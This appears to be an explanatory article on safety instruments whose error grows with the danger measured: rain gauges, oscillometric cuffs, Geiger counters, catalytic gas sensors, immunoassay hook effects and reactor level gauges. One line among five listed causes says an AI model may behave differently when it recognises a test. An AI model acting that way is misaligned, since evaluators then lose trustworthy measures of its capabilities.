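# Safety monitors whose error grows with the danger they measure

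## How an error that grows with the danger delays an alarm

A safety monitor measures a hazardous quantity and raises an alarm when the measurement crosses a limit. The quantity may be the radiation level in a reactor hall, the concentration of a gas, the level of liquid in a tank, the oxygen in a patient's blood, the shaking of the ground, or the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do harmful work. No monitor is exact, but engineers can allow for a small, constant error. Some monitors, however, are accurate in normal conditions and become less accurate as conditions become dangerous. Their alarms sound late, sound without cause, or never sound, and routine checks in normal conditions may not reveal the defect.

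### From true value to alarm

The true value, x, is the actual level of the quantity a monitor measures. The reading, m, is what the instrument reports, and the alarm threshold, T, is the reading at which the alarm sounds. The alarm compares m with T and responds to x only through m, so its timing depends entirely on how m follows x.

The response curve, m = f(x), gives the average reading m for each true value x. A perfect instrument has f(x) = x, so each extra unit of danger adds one unit to the reading, but real curves bend. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) defines an instrument's sensitivity as the change in its indication divided by the corresponding change in the quantity measured, and notes that sensitivity can depend on the value of that quantity. This sensitivity is the slope of the response curve. Where the slope shrinks towards zero, the instrument saturates,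 and a higher true value barely changes the reading. Where the slope is negative, the reading falls as the true value rises, which is called foldover.

A single reading differs from the true value by a bias plus a random error. The bias, f(x) − x, is the systematic part, which JCGM describes as error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" over repeated measurements. The random error varies unpredictably from one reading to the next. Averaging reduces only the random error. If single readings have standard deviation s, the average of n independent readings has standard deviation s/√n, so averaging a hundred readings cuts the scatter tenfold but leaves the bias unchanged.

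A technician can correct a bias once calibration has revealed it. JCGM describes calibration as two steps, first comparing the instrument's indications with the values of trusted standards, then using that comparison to obtain a measured value from an indication. The calibration range is the span of true values over which someone has made the comparison. The response curve is measured only within this range, and any curve beyond it is an assumption, usually that the measured trend continues.

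### A late alarm, worked through

Suppose an instrument has the response curve f(x) = x/(1 + x/200) and an alarm threshold of T = 100, in any unit. At a true value of 10 it reads 9.5, about 5% low. At 50 it reads 40, which is 20% low. At 100, where the designer meant the alarm to sound, it reads 67, so the alarm does not sound.

The alarm sounds when the reading f(x) reaches the threshold T, so the true value at that moment is x_alarm = f⁻¹(T), where f⁻¹ converts a reading back to the true value. Solving m = x/(1 + x/200) for x gives x = m/(1 − m/200), so a threshold of m = 100 gives x = 200. The alarm therefore sounds at twice the level of danger the designer intended, when the reading is 50% low.

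The shortfall as a share of the true value is x/(200 + x), which grows as x increases. A check at x = 10 would have found a shortfall of about 5%, which is within the tolerance of many instruments. A technician who assumed the same percentage error at every level would wrongly expect the alarm at a true value of about 105.

How much time does this cost? Suppose the quantity doubles every D, so that x(t) = x₀·2^(t/D) from a starting level x₀. It reaches T at time D·log₂(T/x₀) and reaches x_alarm at time D·log₂(x_alarm/x₀). Subtracting the first from the second, the starting level cancels and the delay is

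D·log₂(x_alarm/T).

Here x_alarm/T = 2, so the alarm is one doubling late. If the quantity doubles every ten minutes, the delay is ten minutes. The technician who trusted the 5% figure would have predicted 42 seconds. If the quantity instead rises at a steady rate r, the delay is (x_alarm − T)/r.

On a curve like this one, the delay depends heavily on the threshold. Each row below gives the delay if the threshold were set at the reading for one point on the example curve.

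| True value x | Reading m | Shortfall | Delay with T at this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 5% | 0.07 doublings |
| 50 | 40 | 20% | 0.32 doublings |
| 100 | 67 | 33% | 0.58 doublings |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 1 doubling |
| 600 | 150 | 75% | 2 doublings |
| 1,800 | 180 | 90% | 3.3 doublings |

Raising the threshold from 100 to 150 triples the true value at which the alarm sounds. Above 150, that value rises even more steeply with the threshold, because the reading approaches 200 as x grows but never reaches it. An alarm with its threshold at 200 or higher therefore stays silent at every level of danger. In general, the alarm never sounds if every reading on the curve lies below T.

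Foldover makes that condition easier to meet and harder to notice. A second curve, f(x) = x/(1 + (x/150)²), reads only 0.4% low at x = 10, so it passes the routine check by a far wider margin than the first instrument. Yet its reading peaks at 75, when the true value is 150, and then declines, so an alarm set at 100 never sounds. Each reading below the peak also fits two true values. A reading of 35 could mean about 37 or about 600. Lowering the threshold to 60 helps only partly, because the alarm starts at a true value of 75 but stops again at 300 unless it latches (stays on until somebody resets it). Radiation counters can fold over because of dead time, the short interval after each count in which the detector cannot register another.

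Random error can make the alarm sound earlier. On the first curve, the average reading is 86 when the true value is 150. If single readings scatter around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, about two in a thousand will exceed 100 by chance. An alarm that acts on single readings, taken every second, would then probably sound before the true value reached 200. Averaging 25 readings at a time cuts the standard deviation to 1 and almost eliminates these early alarms. The display becomes steadier, which is evidence only of small random error, and the alarm is more consistently late.

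### The rain gauge, a measured case

The tipping-bucket rain gauge, which meteorologists and flood forecasters depend on, has a well-documented response curve of this kind. *Tipping Bucket Rain Gauges in Hydrological Research* (Segovia-Cardozo, Bernal-Basurco and Rodríguez-Sinobas, 2023) explains how these gauges work and why they under-read. A funnel leads rain into one of two small buckets on a pivot. When that bucket holds a set volume, it tips, empties, sends an electrical pulse to a counter and swings the other bucket into place. Tipping takes time, and water that arrives during the movement falls into a bucket that is already full, so the gauge doesn't count it.

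In very light rain, the drips come so slowly that none lands during a tip. As the rain intensifies, more water lands during each tip, so the gauge under-reads by more. In the heaviest rain, the drips merge into a stream that also pushes the bucket over sooner. This offsets part of the loss, so the error does not increase linearly with the rain's intensity.

The effect in rain gauges is modest compared with the worked example. Lanza and Stagi (2008), in *Certified accuracy of rainfall data as a standard requirement in scientific investigations*, report that gauges read 10–15% low on average in rain above 200 millimetres an hour. *On the Use of Dynamic Calibration* cites comparisons by the World Meteorological Organization that found shortfalls of up to 15%, and larger ones in extreme rain. If a gauge reads 15% low, an alarm set to 200 millimetres an hour sounds at a true intensity of about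 235, which is late by roughly a quarter of a doubling in intensity.

The error can also be corrected. Lanza and Stagi ran known flows of water through gauges in a laboratory, computed the percentage error e at each flow, and fitted a curve to e as a function of the reading m. The corrected intensity is then m/(1 + e/100). For two Italian models, this left residual errors below 1%, though the tests used constant flow and had no wind or evaporation. The same method works on the example curve, where e is −m/2 per cent and the corrected reading, m/(1 − m/200), is the true value.

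Correction works only if someone has measured the curve into the dangerous range and the network's operators apply the result. Segovia-Cardozo and colleagues report that operators often do not. Saturation also limits correction, which removes bias but magnifies random error. As the curve flattens, the reading changes less and less with the true value, and soon holds too little information to correct well. On the example curve, an error of one unit in the reading becomes an error of about four units in the corrected value at x = 200, and of about a hundred at x = 1,800.

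### Readings that are too high, and dangers that lie below

If an instrument reads high, f(x) exceeds x, so the alarm sounds at a true value below T and the delay formula gives a negative number. With the alarm set at 100, a gauge that reads 25% high sounds it at a true value of 80, about a third of a doubling early.

An instrument that over-reads gives early warning, which may help in a single event. Over months, the same bias produces false alarms, and people who keep answering them have reason to respond more slowly, mute the device or raise the threshold. Raising the threshold is harmless if the instrument over-reads by the same proportion at every level, but some instruments read high at low levels and low at high ones. Lanza and Stagi point out that the maker of a rain gauge can choose the nominal bucket volume so that the error is zero at one intensity, which makes the gauge over-read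 in lighter rain. It still under-reads in heavier rain. An operator who raised the threshold because of false alarms at low levels would further delay the alarm at high levels.

Some quantities are dangerous when they fall, such as blood pressure, blood oxygen and the water level above a reactor core. The alarm for these sounds when the reading drops below T, so the dangerous error is a reading that is too high. If the quantity halves every D, the delay is D·log₂(T/x_alarm), where x_alarm is now smaller than T.

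Blood pressure monitoring is a clear example. Most hospital patients wear an oscillometric cuff, which squeezes the arm and infers the pressure from small pulsations that the artery transmits to the air in the cuff. The reference method is a catheter inside an artery. *Oscillometric versus invasive blood pressure measurement in patients with shock* (Meidert, Dolch and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in 30 emergency patients whose mean arterial pressure, measured by catheter, was no higher than 60 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the hospital's threshold for dangerously low pressure. Across 75 pairs of simultaneous readings, the cuff averaged 64 mmHg, 13 higher than the catheter's average of 51. In 48 of the 75 pairs (64%), the cuff read above 60 and so failed to detect the dangerously low pressure.

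If the cuff read 13 mmHg high throughout this range, an alarm set at 60 would sound at a true pressure of 47. For a patient whose pressure was falling by 2 mmHg a minute, the alarm would be six and a half minutes late. The real delay would vary widely, since the differences between paired readings had a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. The average difference is also probably a little too high, because the team chose pairs with low catheter readings, which let in chance dips in the catheter reading but not chance rises. The study also covered only one manufacturer's device. But a modest selection effect would hardly explain a miss rate of nearly two in three, and larger studies that Meidert and colleagues cite found the same tendency.

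Their explanation is partly that weak pulsations are harder to read and partly that makers often developed the algorithms on people with normal pressure. *Factors influencing the accuracy of non-invasive blood pressure measurements* reports how well cuff and catheter agreed on mean pressure in patients with cardiogenic shock (failure of the heart to pump enough blood). On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.79 when systolic pressure was above 100 mmHg and 0.36 when it was below. Some of that drop is arithmetical, because coefficients of this type fall when the readings span a narrow range, but the direction is what one would expect from a device that works best on healthy people.

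The *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* reports that cuffs overestimate low pressures and underestimate high ones. The cuff's response curve therefore has a slope of less than one and crosses the line of perfect accuracy somewhere in the normal range. This error delays the alarms for both low and high pressure, yet the cuff is nearly exact when checked on a healthy volunteer.

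Infrequent measurement, as well as bias, can cause a monitor to miss an episode. According to *Intraoperative Invasive Blood Pressure Monitoring and the Potential Pitfalls*, continuous catheter measurement detected nearly twice as many episodes of low pressure as the cuff did. A cuff inflates only every few minutes, so even an accurate one can miss a short episode and may not detect a longer one until the next inflation. This sampling delay adds to the delay from the response curve, and improving the curve does not shorten it.

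An average error over all patients would hide most of this, because the same error can be trivial or grave depending on the patient's true pressure. Meidert and colleagues give two cases in which a cuff reads 20 mmHg too high. Showing 100 when the true mean pressure is 80 doesn't change the treatment, but showing 70 when it is 50 may leave a patient in shock untreated. Only in the second case are the reading and the true pressure on opposite sides of the threshold.

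### Five causes

Five causes account for most known cases of instruments with response curves like these, and the remedy depends on the cause.

1. The danger overwhelms the detector. Events arrive faster than it can register them, as with rain that falls while the bucket is tipping, or the sensing element runs out of capacity.
2. The accident disturbs the gauge. Heat, pressure or boiling changes the conditions on which the measurement relies, so the instrument fails because of the event it should reveal.
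3. Calibration stops short of the danger. Nobody could safely or ethically collect reference readings at the extreme, and the maker extends the curve from healthy people or mild conditions.
4. Processing caps or rejects extreme readings. The sensor responds properly, but a scale with a ceiling flattens the result, or a validity filter (logic that discards readings it classes as implausible) throws out the true reading.
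5. The people or systems under measurement react to it. An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and workers who depend most on a tool may decline to take part in a trial that would take it away.

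## Detectors whose reading falls when the level is very high

A Geiger counter, a flammable-gas detector and a laboratory test for a hormone work on unrelated principles, but each can give a low reading because the true level is very high. Each relies on something in limited supply. The Geiger counter needs time to recover after each count, the gas detector needs oxygen, and the hormone test needs antibodies. At ordinary levels there is enough, and the reading follows the true value closely. At very high levels there is too little, and a further rise in the true value can lower the reading.

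### Dead time in a Geiger counter

A Geiger counter detects radiation one event at a time. *Experiments on Radioactivity in a Virtual Laboratory* (2011) describes its tube as a sealed, gas-filled cylinder with a high-voltage wire along its centre. Radiation entering the tube knocks electrons off some of the gas atoms. These electrons accelerate towards the wire and free many more on the way, and the resulting discharge produces a pulse of current that the electronics register as one count. The discharge also leaves a dense sheath of positive ions around the wire. These ions are far heavier than electrons, so they drift away slowly. Until they have moved far enough, the electric field near the wire is too weak to start another discharge. This recovery period, called the dead time, lasts around 100 microseconds (µs).

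In normal conditions the loss is negligible. The Health Physics Society, an American professional body for radiation safety, discusses a probe that registers 1,800 counts a second in a field of 1 millisievert an hour (mSv/h). The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted for its effect on the body. At 0.0001 mSv/h, typical of natural background, the probe registers about one count every six seconds, so a gap of 100 µs after each count makes no difference.

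Physicists describe what happens at high rates with two standard models. Suppose events arrive at random at a true rate of n a second, the counter registers m a second, and the dead time is τ. In the non-paralysable model, an event that arrives during the dead time goes uncounted and has no other effect. Each registered count leaves the counter dead for τ, so the counter is dead for a total of mτ in every second. During that time n·mτ events arrive, and these are the events it misses. The number missed is also n − m, so n − m = nmτ, which gives

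m = n/(1 + nτ).

As n grows, the reading on this curve rises toward 1/τ, which is 10,000 counts a second for a dead time of 100 µs, and never falls.

In the paralysable model, an event that arrives during the dead time goes uncounted but also restarts the dead time. The counter therefore registers an event only if no other event arrived in the preceding interval τ. To find the chance of that, divide the interval into k short slices. Each slice has a chance nτ/k of containing an event, so all of them are empty with probability (1 − nτ/k)^k, which approaches e^(−nτ) as the slices get shorter. Multiplying the true rate by this probability gives

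m = n·e^(−nτ).

The slope of this curve is e^(−nτ)(1 − nτ), so the reading rises with the true rate n until n = 1/τ and then falls. With a dead time τ of 100 µs, the reading peaks at 3,679 counts a second when the true rate is 10,000.

| True rate n (per second) | Non-paralysable reading | Paralysable reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 909 | 905 |
| 5,000 | 3,333 | 3,033 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,679 |
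| 20,000 | 6,667 | 2,707 |
| 50,000 | 8,333 | 337 |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 5 |

At a true rate of 50,000 events a second, a paralysable counter reads about 337, the same as it would at a true rate of about 349. For a probe with the sensitivity in the Health Physics Society's example, 50,000 events a second would mean a field of about 28 mSv/h, but the display would show 0.19 mSv/h. A person standing in that field would receive in one hour a dose that would take six days to receive at the displayed rate.

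An uncounted event can restart the dead time. Hanks, in *Radiation detection*, describes electronics that register a count each time the voltage from the detector rises through a threshold. A second pulse that arrives before the voltage has dropped back below the threshold adds no count, because it cannot produce a new crossing, but it does add charge, which delays the drop. If pulses arrive fast enough, the voltage stays above the threshold and counting stops.

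*Non-Invertibility of spectral x-ray photon counting data with pileup* (2017) points out that the paralysable and non-paralysable models give similar counts at low rates and different ones at high rates. Real detectors may not match either model. *Experimental observation of anomalous supralinear response of single-photon detectors* (2021) calls single dead-time models "just an approximation" for Geiger counters and mentions hybrid formulas that combine the two kinds of dead time. The paper's own experiments were on light detectors that go dead in a similar way. The paralysable and hybrid formulas explained those measurements no better than the non-paralysable one, and they failed to match the middle of the curve for three of the detectors. A detector therefore still needs to be tested at high rates, whichever formula is used.

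### Measuring the dead time with two sources

The classic way to measure dead time uses two radioactive sources whose strengths need not be known. A technician counts the first source alone, then both together, then the second alone, keeping each source in the same position throughout. Dead time makes the combined reading, R₁₂, smaller than the sum of the separate readings, R₁ + R₂, because the counter misses a larger share of events at the higher rate.

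Under the non-paralysable model, a reading R corresponds to a true rate of R/(1 − Rτ). The true rates must add up, so, leaving aside background radiation,

R₁₂/(1 − R₁₂τ) = R₁/(1 − R₁τ) + R₂/(1 − R₂τ).

The only unknown is the dead time, τ. When the two sources are equally strong, τ = (2R₁ − R₁₂)/(R₁R₁₂), where R₁ is the count rate measured with one source and R₁₂ the rate with both. If each source alone gives 909 counts a second and the pair gives 1,667, the combined rate is 151 below the sum of the separate rates, and the dead time is 100 µs.

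The result depends on a small difference between large numbers, so random error matters. A count of N random events has a standard deviation of about √N. If the technician counts for ten seconds each time, the shortfall of 151 has a standard deviation of about 19, and the estimate of τ is uncertain by roughly 12%. Counting a hundred times longer reduces this uncertainty to about 1%.

Counting for longer does not correct a wrong choice of model. Suppose the counter is paralysable, with a dead time of 100 µs. The same two sources would then read 905 separately and 1,637 together. Using the non-paralysable formula, the technician would calculate a plausible dead time of 116 µs and predict a reading of about 7,300 at a true rate of 50,000, but the actual reading would be 337. The method measures how fast the curve begins to bend, and the curves for both models begin to bend in much the same way.

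*The GRIFFIN Data Acquisition System* (2017) describes a variation that replaces the second source with an electronic pulser. GRIFFIN is an array of germanium gamma-ray detectors. Its operators placed a caesium source near the detectors and switched the pulser on for ten seconds and off for ten, repeating this for about 90 cycles to reduce the random error. Because they knew how many pulses they were adding, they could work out the dead time from the number missing from the combined count. The method measured the fixed, non-paralysable dead time that the electronics imposed on each counting channel, but it would not reveal a detector whose own reading falls when the level is very high.

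### Measuring the current instead of counting

A detector can avoid counting losses by running in current mode instead of counting pulses. Hanks explains that the instrument then measures the average electric current through the detector, which roughly equals the average charge from each event multiplied by the rate of events. Overlapping pulses still add to the current, so the instrument doesn't need to separate them.

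An ion chamber is a gas-filled detector with a voltage high enough to collect the charge that radiation frees but too low to start the discharges of a Geiger tube. It therefore doesn't form the ion sheath that makes a Geiger tube go dead. In very intense fields, some electrons and ions recombine before they reach the electrodes, but the chamber remains usable far above the rates that overwhelm a typical Geiger tube. At low rates, the current from a few events is too small to measure easily. Geiger counters are popular because they give a clear pulse for each event.

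An overload circuit combines the two approaches. Ludlum Measurements, a maker of radiation instruments, explains that when the field is too strong, the pulses from a Geiger tube or a scintillation detector (which converts radiation into flashes of light) shrink below the counting threshold, so the reading falls and the meter may appear dead. The direct current through the detector, however, keeps rising. The overload circuit monitors that current and, once it passes a set level, drives the needle to full scale or turns on a warning light.

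For a Geiger tube, Ludlum Measurements recommends setting the overload warning to trigger between the meter's full-scale reading and the point at which the reading stops rising as the radiation field increases. A lower setting would trigger warnings within the instrument's working range, and a higher one would leave a range of radiation levels in which the reading falls with no warning.

The right setting also depends on the detector. A scintillation detector typically needs a trigger between 0.5 and 1 microampere, but a flat "pancake" Geiger tube draws 2 to 3 microamperes in a field of only 10 millirad an hour. A technician who swaps one type for the other without readjusting the circuit can leave it too sensitive or too slow to respond.

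During routine calibration, technicians often test the counting electronics with a pulser in place of the detector. One of Ludlum's pulsers draws 0.5 microamperes at 1,000 volts, which is enough to trigger some overload circuits. The technician must then disable or readjust the circuit for the test and set it again with the detector connected. If the technician forgets to set it again, the instrument passes calibration but is no longer protected against foldover.

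### The off-scale monitor at Goiânia

Even a full-scale reading can mislead if the person holding the instrument takes it for a fault. This happened in Goiânia, Brazil, in September 1987, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1988 accident report. Two men had removed the radiation source from a disused radiotherapy clinic, and one had broken open its capsule of caesium-137. Pieces spread across the city through the scrap trade, and families handled the glowing powder for days. On 28 September, a woman who believed the powder was making people ill took the remains of the source by bus to a public health office.

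The next morning, the authorities telephoned a visiting medical physicist and asked him to take measurements. He borrowed a monitor from a government office that prospected for uranium. It suited the faint radiation from rocks, with a range of 0.02 to 30 micrograys an hour (for gamma rays, a gray is about equal to a sievert). He switched it on some distance from the health office, and the needle went straight to full scale whichever way he pointed it. He assumed the monitor was defective and went back for another.

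His assumption was reasonable, because a needle that stays at the end of the scale whichever way the monitor points does look broken, and nobody had told him to expect an enormous source. But the field exceeded 30 micrograys an hour in every direction, so a working monitor would also have stayed at the end of its scale. Investigators later measured 0.4 sieverts an hour at one metre from the remains, about 13,000 times the top of the monitor's range. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so without walls or absorption by the air, the monitor would have gone off scale anywhere within about 115 metres.

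The physicist switched on the replacement monitor as he left the prospecting office, and by the time he reached the health office he was convinced there was a major source nearby. Starting farther away probably helped, since he could watch the reading change as he approached, and a second monitor was unlikely to have the same fault. He arrived at 10:20, just in time to dissuade the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

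The mistake delayed the response by part of a morning. The four people who died from radiation had been exposed days earlier, so the delay did not cause their deaths, but a slightly longer one could have led to contamination of the river. It was lucky that, by the IAEA's account, the monitor stayed at full scale, because the physicist found this odd enough to fetch another. A detector whose reading fell at very high levels might have shown a moderate, believable value, and he would have had much less reason to question it.

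### Gas sensors that run out of oxygen

Many flammable-gas detectors contain a catalytic sensor, a small heated element that burns the gas on its surface. As Firth, Jones and Jones explain in *Flammable Gas Detectors*, the burning heats a platinum coil, raising its electrical resistance, and a circuit converts the change into a reading. The scale usually runs from zero to 100% of the lower flammable limit (LFL), the lowest concentration in air that can ignite. Up to that limit, the signal is proportional to the gas concentration.

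The sensor needs oxygen from the surrounding air to burn the gas, and a large gas release pushes that air out. Each molecule of methane needs two of oxygen to burn completely. Air is 20.9% oxygen, so a mixture in which methane makes up a fraction c contains 0.209(1 − c) of oxygen, enough to burn 0.1045(1 − c) of methane. The oxygen is just sufficient when c is about 9.5%. Below that concentration, all the methane that reaches the sensor can burn, and the reading rises with c. Above it, oxygen limits the burning, and the reading falls until it reaches zero in pure methane.

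Firth and colleagues put methane's lower limit at 5.3%. By this calculation, the signal falls back below its value at that limit when the air is about 49% methane, but Firth and colleagues report that the misleading range starts at about 40%. Incomplete burning releases less heat, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

A reading of 25% of the LFL could therefore mean 1.3% methane or, by the same calculation, about 87%. An alarm set at 25% would stay silent at concentrations above about 87%. People cannot breathe such a mixture, and although it contains too much gas to ignite, it becomes explosive as air mixes in.

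In a leak that grows steadily around a working sensor, the reading passes through the alarm level as it rises, so the alarm sounds on time. The harm comes later, if the alarm resets itself as the reading falls and someone concludes that the gas has cleared. The risk is greater when someone takes the first reading inside a rich mixture. For a simple meter, Firth and colleagues advise watching the needle as gas enters the instrument. It will swing past full scale before returning to a low value, and will do so again when the user takes the instrument back into clean air. This check works only if someone is watching when the needle swings.

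The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres* (2011), which reproduces the 2007 international standard IEC 60079-29-2, warns that when the gas concentration is above the lower flammable limit (LFL), a catalytic sensor may wrongly show it as below the limit. Detectors that fully comply with the related performance standard must therefore have a "locking overrange indication", a warning that stays on once the reading goes over range. The Bureau cautions that stand-alone sensors and older equipment may lack this feature. BSI's *Explosive atmospheres* (2015), a later edition of the guidance, has replaced the 2007 text.

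A latch works only if the instrument registers the peak. Some portable detectors switch their sensors on and off to save battery power or reduce contamination. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, these detectors can give a false response if a high concentration arrives while the power is off. The gas may already be too rich to measure correctly when the sensor restarts, so the reading may never go over range, whereas a continuously powered sensor's reading would.

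Nitrogen or carbon dioxide used to purge tanks can cause the same shortage of oxygen, leaving a catalytic sensor reading low or zero while flammable gas is present. The latch gives little protection here, because the oxygen may run short before the reading has ever been high. A separate oxygen sensor does help, and many portable detectors include one. Its alarm is typically set at 19% to 19.5% oxygen, and a mixture of 87% methane and 13% air would trigger it because it contains less than 3%.

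Infrared sensors do not need oxygen, because they measure how much of an infrared beam the gas absorbs at particular wavelengths. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists "no ambiguity at concentrations above the LFL" among their advantages, along with immunity to chemicals that poison catalysts. But infrared sensors cannot detect hydrogen, so a site with a hydrogen hazard needs another method.

Firth and colleagues describe two further remedies. One is a valve that mixes the sample with a known proportion of air, so that there is enough oxygen to burn the gas. Multiplying the reading by the mixing ratio gives the true concentration. The other is an additional sensor that measures how well the gas conducts heat and needs no oxygen to work. Its signal makes up for the loss in the catalytic signal, and the sum of the two signals stays above the value for the flammable limit however rich the mixture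 becomes.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates major industrial hazards, lists in *Leak / gas detection* what a site's safety report should address. The list includes whether the detectors are effective at the concentrations required, and the possibility that a detector "fails in undetected unsafe state (reading zero)". It leaves the operator to show that the chosen detector will not give a reassuring reading in a dangerous release, without prescribing a latch or an infrared sensor. This would be hard to show for a catalytic sensor without a latch.

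Exposure to rich gas can also spoil later readings. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that a catalytic sensor may need hours to recover or may change permanently. Firth and colleagues attribute this partly to carbon from incomplete burning, which collects on the catalyst and can break it up. After a large release, a sensor therefore needs to be retested with a known gas before anyone relies on it.

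### The hook effect in laboratory tests

A sandwich immunoassay measures a substance, such as a hormone, with two sets of antibodies, proteins that bind to one particular target. *Interpretation of common endocrine laboratory tests* describes the steps. The laboratory adds the blood sample to a tube containing a solid surface coated with capture antibodies. It also adds signal antibodies, which carry a detectable label. A hormone molecule binds to a capture antibody at one site and a signal antibody at another, forming the "sandwich". Washing removes everything not attached to the surface, and an instrument measures the remaining label. More hormone normally means more sandwiches and a stronger signal.

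If there is far more hormone than antibody, most capture antibodies hold a hormone molecule with no signal antibody attached. Most signal antibodies attach to free-floating hormone molecules, which are washed away, so the signal falls as the concentration rises. The hook effect is named after the resulting downward bend in the curve.

In a simplified model, a tube contains C capture antibodies, L signal antibodies and N hormone molecules, and each antibody binds one hormone molecule firmly. When N is smaller than both C and L, almost every hormone molecule forms a sandwich, so the signal is about N. When N is larger than both, a hormone molecule has a chance C/N of binding to a capture antibody and a chance L/N of binding to a signal antibody. The number of sandwiches is then N × (C/N) × (L/N), or CL/N, so doubling the hormone halves the signal. If C and L are both 1,000 units, samples with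 100 and 10,000 units of hormone both give a reading of about 100.

The laboratory can tell the two samples apart by diluting each one twentyfold. The weaker sample then contains 5 units and reads 5, which the laboratory multiplies by 20 to get the original result of 100. The stronger sample now contains 500 units, few enough for the antibodies to handle, so it reads 500 and the corrected result is 10,000. Dilution has raised the stronger sample's raw reading from 100 to 500, which could not happen on the normal part of the curve.

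The test for the hormone prolactin is a well-known example. Some tumours of the pituitary gland, called prolactinomas, release very large amounts of this hormone. *Hyperprolactinaemia* gives an expected concentration above 10,000 micrograms per litre for tumours larger than 3 centimetres. But *Controversial issues in the management of hyperprolactinemia and prolactinomas* explains that when the hook effect occurs, the reported result is usually slightly raised or, less often, normal. A doctor may then mistake the tumour for another kind and choose the wrong treatment.

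If the scan shows a large tumour but prolactin is only mildly raised, the doctor has reason to question the result. *Hyperprolactinaemia* recommends repeating the test on a sample diluted 1:100. The laboratory can also let the hormone bind to the first antibody, then wash away the excess before adding the second. Many newer prolactin tests are not susceptible to this error, so the risk depends on which test the laboratory uses.

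*Spurious Serum Hormone Immunoassay Results* lists other affected tests, including some for markers of thyroid cancer and for the pregnancy hormone hCG, which certain tumours also produce. In patients tested for these cancers, a high level is evidence of disease, so the test is most likely to fail in those with the most disease.

*Occurrence and potential implications of the hook effect*, a Swedish study of patients' samples, examined a test for antibodies against *Borrelia burgdorferi*, a bacterium that causes Lyme disease. The substance measured was itself an antibody, but excess again lowered the signal. No sample read higher than 239 units per millilitre before dilution, but the highest result after dilution was 7,434. Of 262 samples that the researchers diluted, 70 (27%) showed the hook effect.

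The 70 affected samples were 27% of the 262 samples but only 1.2% of the 5,639 from which those were drawn. The real proportion in the larger set could be somewhat higher, because the researchers did not dilute every sample. High antibody levels are less immediately dangerous than an undetected tumour. The study is still strong evidence about the instrument, because both sets of readings came from the same samples, so differences between patients cannot explain the gap.

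Diluting every sample left 58 of the 262 too dilute to give a useful result. About 95% of the samples with the hook effect had read above 98.7 before dilution, while about 95% of the overdiluted ones had read below 96. A laboratory using this test could therefore dilute only the samples that read above a cut-off near these values and still catch most of the errors, though a different test would need its own cut-off.

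Some laboratories offer dilution as a separate test, but a doctor has to suspect an error to request it, and has little reason to when the result is believable. *Upfront dilution of ferritin samples to reduce hook effect* describes a hospital laboratory that dilutes samples from the start when measuring ferritin, an iron-storage protein. The hospital treats patients with certain rare inflammatory diseases that can raise ferritin to concentrations orders of magnitude above the usual range. Routine dilution protects these patients without anyone having to identify them first.

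### Telling the two true values apart

A single reading from any of these instruments can fit two true values, one safe and one dangerous. No correction formula can determine which is right from that reading alone, so a person or an automatic device has to supply a second piece of information.

A test similar to dilution works for radiation, because doubling the distance from a small source cuts the true rate to a quarter. A paralysable counter with a dead time of 100 µs reads 337 counts per second when the true rate is either 349 or 50,000. Moving to twice the distance lowers the reading to about 86 if the true rate was 349, but raises it to about 3,580 if the true rate was 50,000. A reading that rises as the user moves away is a sign of foldover, as is a blood test result that rises after dilution.

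An overload circuit measures a different quantity, and so does an oxygen sensor next to a catalytic sensor. A latched alarm records that the reading went over range before it fell. Adding instruments of the same kind provides much less information. Three identical Geiger counters in a field of 50,000 events a second would all read about 337, and a majority-vote system would reject an ion chamber that gave a different reading.

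## Level gauges disturbed by the accident they should reveal

An accident that changes the level of a liquid can also disturb the gauge measuring it. This failure is less direct than that of a Geiger counter in an intense field, which receives more radiation than it can count. A reactor losing its cooling water heats its surroundings and often loses pressure, and both can empty the column of water the gauge relies on. In a refinery tower, heat makes the liquid expand and rise but also makes it less dense, which one common type of gauge registers as a lower level.

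### Weighing the vessel against a column of water

A boiling-water reactor makes steam in the same vessel that holds its fuel. The fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so water must still cover it. Operators cannot see inside the hot, pressurised, radioactive vessel, so they rely on gauges that measure a difference in pressure to determine the water level.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a gauge with two water-filled pipes and a transmitter. The first pipe, the reference leg, hangs from a condensing chamber that opens into the steam at the top of the vessel. Steam condenses in the chamber and keeps this pipe full to a constant height. The second pipe, the variable leg, joins the vessel lower down. The transmitter measures how much higher the pressure is at the bottom of the reference leg than at the bottom of the variable leg.

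Take heights from the point where the variable leg joins the vessel. The reference column reaches a height R, the water in the vessel reaches a height h, and steam fills the space above it. The steam pressure at the top acts on both sides and cancels, which leaves only the weight of the fluids:

Δp = g[ρ_r·R − ρ_w·h − ρ_s·(R − h)].

Here Δp is the pressure difference, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and ρ_r, ρ_w and ρ_s are the densities of the reference water, the vessel water and the steam. Solving for the level gives

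h = [(ρ_r − ρ_s)·R − Δp/g]/(ρ_w − ρ_s).

The transmitter measures only Δp. The height R and the three densities are assumptions that the technician builds into the scale during calibration.

Suppose the reference column is 10 m high and the vessel holds 4 m of water. If all the water is cool and the steam weighs almost nothing, the pressure difference equals the weight of 6 m of water, about 59 kilopascals. If the reference column then loses 3 m of water, the difference falls to the weight of 3 m of water. The gauge is calibrated for a 10 m column, so it now shows a level of 7 m, although the vessel still holds 4 m.

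The exact error depends on the densities of the water and steam. At a boiling-water reactor's normal pressure, the vessel water is at about 286 °C and has a density of roughly 740 kilograms per cubic metre, the steam about 37, and the cooler reference water about 990. On a gauge calibrated for those conditions, each lost metre of reference column adds (990 − 37)/(740 − 37), or about 1.36 m, to the reading, so losing 3 m adds 4.1 m. Heat also causes a smaller error before any water is lost. Warming a 10 m reference column from 40 °C to 140 °C reduces its density by about 7%, which raises the reading by roughly 0.7 m on a gauge calibrated for cool water.

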